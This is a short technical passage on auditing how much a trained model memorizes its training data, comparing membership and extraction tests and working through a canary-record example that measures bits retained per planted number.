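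An auditor can't assume that a model forgets the records most in need of protection. In the tasks Brown and colleagues studied, an accurate learner has to memorize the unique records. Differentially private training limits this memorization, but it also lowers accuracy on such tasks. Membership tests and extraction tests also can't replace each other. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack could detect a text's membership in the training data and how easily they could extract the text.

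An auditor who controls the training data can measure how much a model retains by planting random records in that data. Suppose the auditor inserts records for 1,000 invented customers, each with a random nine-digit number, which has an entropy of 29.9 bits. Of these records, 900 appear once and 100 appear 50 times. After training, the model needs an average of 29.5 bits to encode a number that appeared once and 6 bits for one that appeared 50 times. It has therefore retained at least 0.4 bits per number in the first group and 23.9 in the second. The average over all 1,000 numbers is about 2.8 bits, which is not close to the figure for either group.

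Even the 0.4 bits could mean that the model has learned 12 of the 900 numbers completely and nothing about the rest, so the auditor has to look at each number separately. Because the numbers are random, a model that has retained nothing about one of them has at most a 1 in 2^k chance of saving k bits or more on it by luck. A saving of 20 bits on a single planted number would happen by luck at most once in a million, so it is strong evidence of memorization even if the model saves nothing on the other 999.
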